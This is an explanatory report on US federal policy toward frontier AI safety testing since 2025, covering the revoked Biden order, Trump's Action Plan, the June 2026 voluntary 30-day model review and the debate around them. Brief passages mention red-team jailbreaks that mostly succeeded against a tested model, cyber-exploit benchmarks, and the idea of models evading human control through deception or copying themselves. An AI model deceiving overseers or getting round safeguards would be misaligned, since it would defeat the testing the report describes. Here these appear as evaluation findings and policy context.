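# The US federal government's position on frontier AI safety testing and international coordination since 2025

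## Who makes federal AI policy, and what was in place in January 2025

US federal policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, covers whether anyone should test these models for dangerous abilities before public release, who should run the tests, and how far the US should coordinate with other governments. President Joe Biden's administration began federal testing in 2024. President Donald Trump's administration revoked Biden's main AI order on its first day in office, 20 January 2025, and in June 2026 ordered its own review of frontier models, which it describes as voluntary. Congress has passed no law making such a review compulsory, so most of the policy rests on presidential orders, agreements with companies, and powers that Congress gave to agencies before these models existed.

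### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. Seven companies signed safety pledges in July 2023. The text of those pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), put the frontier at GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, with DALL-E 2 for images, but all of these are now far behind it.

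A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities or its safeguards before the developer releases it to the public. The developer gives outside testers access for a limited time, and they report back their findings. The first joint American and British evaluation covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, described the tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Government staff asked the model technical questions, gave it software tools and tasks to complete, had scientists watch it work, and tried to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. It solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best model they compared it with solved 35%. Publicly known tricks for getting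 round the safeguards worked in most cases. Anthropic had the findings before release, but nothing obliged it to act on them. The testers called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Hacking ability has driven much of the policy since 2026. One test of it, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Testers record how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each flaw, which is code that lets an outsider use the flaw to make the program do things its makers never intended. The model may only crash the program. It may go on to read and write memory that should be off limits, then control which instructions the program runs next, and finally run any code the attacker likes.

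In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, gave this test to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. To test broader attack skills, the testers used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and its builders deliberately included a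 route for the attacker, so success there is evidence that a model can break into small, weakly defended systems but only weak evidence that it can break into well-defended ones. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities rather than their refusals. Kimi K3 was already on sale when they tested it, but the same method works before release.

### What a president can order without Congress

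Both administrations have worked mainly through executive orders, which are written directives from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction from Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal force only if the president is using a power that the Constitution gives the office or that Congress has delegated. Presidents have broad power within the executive branch and can tell agencies what to build, whom to consult and by what date. Imposing a duty on a private company is harder and normally takes a statute, and new money has to come from Congress.

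The standard case on the president's power to issue executive orders is a 1952 Supreme Court decision that struck down President Harry Truman's attempt to seize the country's steel mills. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* treats it as a landmark. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's scale from that case, under which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

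Orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can revoke one with a signature. Congress can cancel the effect of an order based on power it delegated, but it cannot directly revoke one based on powers the Constitution gives only to the president. Companies that object to an order usually have to challenge the agency that carries it out, because the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, does not cover the president's own decisions.

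Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to hand over information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the act as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. Trump's main AI order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the "June 2 order"), names no statute that would let him compel companies to take part in its model review. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary framework for developers and provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

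### The agencies, the White House and Congress

Two Commerce Department agencies work on AI policy, NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. It houses CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 (it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, but this report uses "CAISI" for convenience). The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Its AI work was mostly about chips until June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes.

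The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified and military networks, and it has some of the government's best hackers. Under the June 2 order, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of the public. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, which surprised some people given CAISI's experience.

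Within the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy with a few dozen staff, and reportedly drafted much of the June 2 order. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and has a say in the classified test. But Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, cautions that power in the White House is informal and can shift quickly. It reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for the voluntary approach.

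The Treasury shows most clearly how fast the set of agencies making AI policy changes. It had little to do with AI policy until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* rated the model's hacking skills a step up on earlier frontier models. The June 2 order gave the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse for software flaws and a joint lead on the model review, with the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA.

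Congress could settle most of these arrangements by statute, and it also controls funding. In January 2026 it approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the basic choice for legislators as whether to keep the voluntary approach or make some tests a federal requirement before release. Some existing bills and drafts would require such tests.

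### What the Biden administration left

The only binding arrangement for frontier models that Trump inherited was the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110. Developers took part in the others voluntarily.

The first step was a set of eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the commitments that matter most for safety, the companies agreed to have internal and external testers attack new models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability of a model to copy itself; to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a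 trained model, from theft; and to publish reports on what each major new model could do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and they included no penalties. The companies intended them to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so under their own terms a change of president did not end them.

Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went further. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly useful model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies building one had to tell the government about their training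 plans, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

Until Commerce could write a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

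The order's reporting section required companies to report on safety tests but did not explicitly require them to run any. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to disclose the tests they had chosen to run in certain areas. After that, they were to report results based on NIST's guidance, which came closer to a duty to test. Companies did not need anyone's approval to release a model. Accounts of the order often make it stricter than it was. For example, PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, writes that it required developers to conduct safety tests and share the results before release.

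Commerce collected the first information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports quarterly and give companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Officials expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and thought that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The compulsory part of Biden's system was therefore quite small when Trump revoked the order.

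The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, grew out of the same order. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The Sonnet evaluation followed within weeks. The agreements were memoranda of understanding and were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They did not cover the other frontier developers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Because the agreements did not depend on Order 14110, its repeal did not cancel them.

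The Biden administration pursued international coordination on AI safety through a series of summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the second, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their national testing institutes. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Just before the meeting, Commerce announced a domestic counterpart, a taskforce on national security risks chaired by the US AI Safety Institute, whose members included the NSA and ten Energy Department laboratories (Smith, 2024, *US Government Team Formed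 to Serve as AI Watchdog*).

### Timeline since January 2025

- **20–23 January 2025:** Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House releases its AI Action Plan.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, on a national AI policy framework and state AI laws.
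- **Late February 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the June 2 order.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models; both return on 1 July.
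- **August 2026:** The administration finalises the voluntary framework.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House.
- **4 October 2026:** The White House announces its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

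## The case for federal restraint

For most of 2025, federal policy rested on the view that Washington should not write safety rules for AI developers, at least not yet. Vice President JD Vance, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "AI and crypto czar", made this case for the administration, with support from free-market think tanks. They accepted some government work on AI risk, and the administration's main policy document included calls for tests of frontier models, research into how models work, and tighter checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They objected to rules that would make a company seek approval, or answer to a new regulator, before it built or sold a model.

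### The January 2025 orders

Trump repealed Order 14110 on the first day of his second term as part of a broader order, number 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). On 23 January 2025 he signed Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two-page text makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It calls for AI systems free from ideological bias but does not contain the word "safety".

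Order 14179 directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Rather than cancel all of those actions, it directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that got in the way of American dominance. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. The order describes existing policies as barriers to innovation, but it doesn't name one that had slowed a developer down.

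### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance gave the reasons for restraint on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four points.

He began by saying that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States on American-designed chips, and that other countries were welcome to buy them and to copy the American approach to regulation. He wanted international rules that help the technology along rather than strangle it. The US did not sign the summit's joint statement (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

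He then said regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He cited Europe, where small firms face high legal costs under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and some companies block European users. He also said the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the company requesting it.

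Vance's third point was about ideological bias and censorship. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, criticised European rules on misinformation, and promised that American systems would never restrict citizens' free speech. His last point was that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings".

The argument against safety rules rests mainly on the points about regulation and censorship. The other two points mostly state goals, and the one on jobs is a prediction for which he gave little support. The European examples, the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, regulate personal data and online content across a huge number of businesses, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of testing a few frontier models.

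Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He promised to protect AI and chips from theft and misuse, and he ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, saying that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his assurance that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

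Listeners drew different conclusions from Vance's speech. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build and sell new technology without asking first. The policy researcher Brundage had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. He wrote in *Emergency blog post* that he thought Vance might accept very light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, but admitted he was inferring this.

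### What the AI Action Plan removed and kept

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the White House objected more to what Order 14110 might have led to than to what it did, writing that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Most of the deregulation in the plan consists of instructions to look for rules that hinder AI. The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations held AI back, and the budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The plan also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, had opened under Biden, and of the commission's past orders and settlements. The aim was to drop any legal theory that would "unduly burden" AI innovation. NIST was to delete references to misinformation,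 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. The plan also proposed limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome AI laws.

The list of what the plan kept, or added, is long:

- **National security tests.** CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan reasons that because America leads in AI, risks found in American models give early warning of what its adversaries will soon have.
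- **Research on how models work.** The plan admits that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes a programme under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to attack.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan wants this enforced and rejects "voluntary attestation" as too weak.
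- **Security and incident response.** The government would set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats, update its plans for responding to AI failures, and enforce chip export controls more strictly.

The federal restraint of 2025 was selective. The plan called for duties on laboratories that order DNA, as a condition of their federal funding, and on companies that export chips. For developers of frontier models, it relied on partnership. It did not require them to submit models for testing or give the government power to delay a release if a test went badly. It also let developers decide whether to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

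The White House presented the plan as a way to win a race. In its announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", and Sacks warned against "Orwellian uses of AI".

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump issued executive orders alongside the plan, as *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy* describes. One of them, Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", builds on a line in the plan directing the government to contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The order sets two standards for the models that agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out.

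The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. Its supporters can fairly argue that any buyer may decide what to buy. But officials have to judge whether a model is neutral, and a developer that sells the same model to everyone may adjust it for all its customers to keep the government's business. 404 Media reported that Anthropic responded by promising the administration that its AI was not woke.

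### What the position still claims in 2026

The administration began 2026 with the same message. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) reminded delegates in New Delhi that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

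The fullest statement of this case is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. It asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. It also recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had proposed a federal version in his SANDBOX Act of September 2025. The framework also asks Congress to stop the government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. On frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and make plans for any dangers, in consultation with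 developers.

Anthropic's Mythos model put this position under strain within weeks. Goldman reports that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". (The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.) A draft order that month would have given the government 90 days to review a model. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) summarises press reports that Trump shelved the draft around 21 May after Sacks urged him to reconsider. Sacks had already left his post as czar but was still advising the president.

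The June 2 order cut the period to 30 days and ruled out licensing. When the New York Times described the order as a form of oversight, the White House science office replied on social media that it was not overseeing "all new models", because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Daily and colleagues shorten this to a statement that the White House was not conducting model oversight, but the full wording, in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), is narrower. The office called oversight of every model overreach and defended a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The same conservative site quotes Sacks as saying that the order should cover only a real jump in those abilities, such as Mythos, and not routine updates.

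In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance noted with relief that the order avoided an approval process like the FDA's for drugs. The law firm Haug Partners gave a more practical reason for keeping the review voluntary, which is that the president may lack the power to compel companies to take part.

Sacks restated the case in September, after Anthropic and other companies had called for a slowdown. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress for regulation, his proposals were poorly received outside the company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (1 December 2026).

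### The premises and the replies to them

The speeches and documents make the same argument from five premises: early rules protect large firms from competition, the predicted harms have not appeared, existing law already deals with misuse, a government that can approve models will use that power to control speech, and delay helps America's rivals.

The claims about competition, past harms and delay are empirical, so evidence could in principle settle them. Whether existing law is enough is partly a legal question and partly a practical one about how well courts and agencies work. The claim about speech is a forecast of how officials will behave, and people who accept it may still disagree about how much of that risk to take in exchange for safety.

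**Early rules protect large firms.** Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state rules that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vance, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash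 with Trump administration*.

Brundage had already answered a general version of this argument after the Paris speech. He agreed that politicians should watch for regulatory capture, but pointed out that large companies were not the only ones giving the warnings. An international scientific report had given similar ones, and it seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders kept talking about catastrophe even though they had little to gain from it under this administration.

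Whether a particular rule would hurt small firms depends on whom it covers, not on anyone's motives. The reporting duty in Order 14110 covered so few companies that it would hardly have affected the startups and graduate students that Vance wanted to protect. It might still have raised costs for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that capture is a danger and concludes that the government should regulate without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

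**The predicted harms have not appeared.** Sacks argued this in an August 2025 post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He disputed the forecast that one model would start improving itself, leave all the others behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking each other, and their models performed at similar levels. He also wrote that open models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the price, and that AI still could not set its own goals and people had to prompt it heavily and check its work. He conceded that all this could change.

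Sacks's evidence counted against the forecast of a single runaway model, at least as things stood that summer, but it had much less bearing on misuse. If several companies have models of similar ability, a dangerous skill that appears in one will probably soon appear in the others, and rules for the leading company alone would not contain it. Eight months after the post, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Even Loesel (2026), who argues against federal vetting in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, says that Mythos could do this autonomously. This capability is dangerous but not itself a catastrophe, so Sacks can still say that the worst predictions have not come true. But testing before release is meant to catch dangers before they harm anyone, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that such testing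 is unnecessary.

**Existing law covers misuse.** Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and the March framework would leave states free to enforce such general laws. In September 2026 Sacks went further and argued that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline developers. Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product that harms them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen product liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026.

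The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but the suit comes after the damage. A victim may struggle to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, and a very large attack could cause more damage than any developer can pay for. The administration has also tried to narrow the existing law on which this premise relies. The Action Plan set out to soften the Federal Trade Commission's approach to AI, and the March framework would stop states from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, which is the typical form of misuse.

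**Approval powers invite political control of speech.** In an August 2025 post, Sacks called a "marriage of corporate and state power" the most likely bad outcome from AI, and he thought competition between several strong companies made it harder to bring about. Loesel, an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, describes how it might happen. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots and similar services in 2023. Registration became licensing when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Loesel argues that an American agency able to block a company's revenue could make similar demands. It might first require proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, then under a later president ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would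 prefer that companies voluntarily give CAISI access to models with major new abilities a few weeks before release.

China shows that registration can turn into censorship, but it has neither independent courts nor a First Amendment, so the example can't show how likely this is in the United States. A law could also limit the government to specific tests unrelated to a model's opinions, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Leaving approval powers out of the law does not keep politics out. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she feared even the new evaluations would become "another political tool". By mid-June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House opposed regulation but intervened case by case without clear rules. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,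 called that month's actions an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. Officials with no written standard can favour or punish a company more easily than officials who must apply a published test.

**Delay helps rivals.** R Street argues that if regulation weakens American companies, authoritarian governments will fill the gap, and NewsBusters reports that Trump shelved the May draft over concern about losing ground to China. The strength of this argument depends on how long a rule would delay a model and what it would achieve in the meantime. Some rules might slow both American developers and their rivals. Brundage, for example, wants security requirements in federal contracts because stealing a model saves a competitor years of work. Sacks himself treated the burden of pre-release review as a matter of degree, calling the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies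 could now take part without delaying their releases.

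## The case for government testing of models that threaten national security

By the spring of 2026, several of the administration's own security officials had concluded that restraint could leave the government without access to a model able to break into banks or military networks until the day hostile states got it too. They wanted to see such models early, so that agencies and the operators of critical systems could fix their weak points before an adversary had the same model.

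### What Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and financial institutions, and it also shared the model with the government. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, jointly called the urgent meeting with bank chiefs about the model, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The Pentagon had by then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

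Outside testing supported the alarm. Britain's AI Security Institute rated the model's hacking skills a step up from earlier frontier models. Hacking involves both finding flaws and exploiting them, and both abilities matter to the officials' case. A model that is good at exploiting known flaws endangers every organisation that is slow to install updates. But the promise that early access will let defenders discover hidden flaws first depends on the model's skill at finding them.

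Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came almost level with Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations, on 30 April according to the law firm Jones Walker, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5. Kahn called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. By 2 June Anthropic had given another 150 organisations access to Mythos.

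Officials split into three camps over how far to go, according to Politico's anonymous sources, as summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Sacks favoured innovation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries could turn them into weapons. Wiles and Bessent formed the third camp.

The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says in a one-page summary that advanced models can find previously unknown flaws on their own, write working exploits for them, and run complex attacks with little human help. The argument for early access is mainly that defenders who get a model first can start fixing flaws before attackers begin using it. Once the model is on sale, both sides can use it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

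A developer can give defenders a head start without the government, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The argument for giving the government access first is that it has things companies lack, such as classified knowledge of what adversaries are doing and access to military and intelligence networks. The government also wants to use these models. Three days after the June 2 order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review window to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses, so the same agencies would be judging how dangerous a model is and looking for ways to use it.

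### From 90 days to 30

White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in late April. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not be able to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Agencies fought over model evaluation, which Commerce wanted to keep at CAISI and the intelligence agencies wanted to run themselves. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cybersecurity skills found elsewhere in the government.

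The draft that came out of these talks asked developers to give the government access for up to 90 days. It was voluntary and included a clause ruling out licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein called it about as mild a response as a serious government could make. They accepted that companies that took part would ship later than those that did not, that officials could favour some firms when choosing who got early access, and that a later government might use the scheme as a template for a compulsory one. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so the government could be testing all six at once under a 90-day window.

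On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on flights, the White House cancelled it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Accounts conflict over who persuaded the president. Sacks had attended briefings that week and had reportedly signalled that he would not object. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that he began to warn the night before the ceremony that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory, and that he called the president on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff. Kahn, citing Politico, adds that Sacks feared the review would work as a licence in practice and slow releases.

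Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign the order, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's call. Semafor's sources still credited Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg with the cancellation, and said the three had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Sacks's role in the cancellation is therefore much better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

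Within the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the draft. More than 60 figures from Trump's own movement, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that week asking him to go further and have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend, and Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

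The signed order differs little from the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by consultants at BGR, lists two notable changes to the part on frontier models. The signed order cuts the maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. The Washington Times (2026) lists a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists as new, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already described one in the leaked draft.

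Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the window and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. Since the May draft was already voluntary and included that clause, the cancellation mainly shortened the window.

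The first reactions to the order were positive. Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", and OpenAI and Google welcomed it too. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions, with technical expertise and broad public input. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the policy but said the administration was having to redo "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

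*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the order was unlikely to change much in practice. Five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly brought more agencies into an existing arrangement.

### The procedure in the order

Section 3 of the order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build the system within 60 days, by 1 August, in consultation with the White House and Commerce.

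Officials first had to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order directs them to "develop and maintain" it, so they can presumably change the tests as models improve. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models". The order, however, only has officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company planning a release could run the tests itself under the fact sheet's description, but under the order it would have to wait for the government to share a result.

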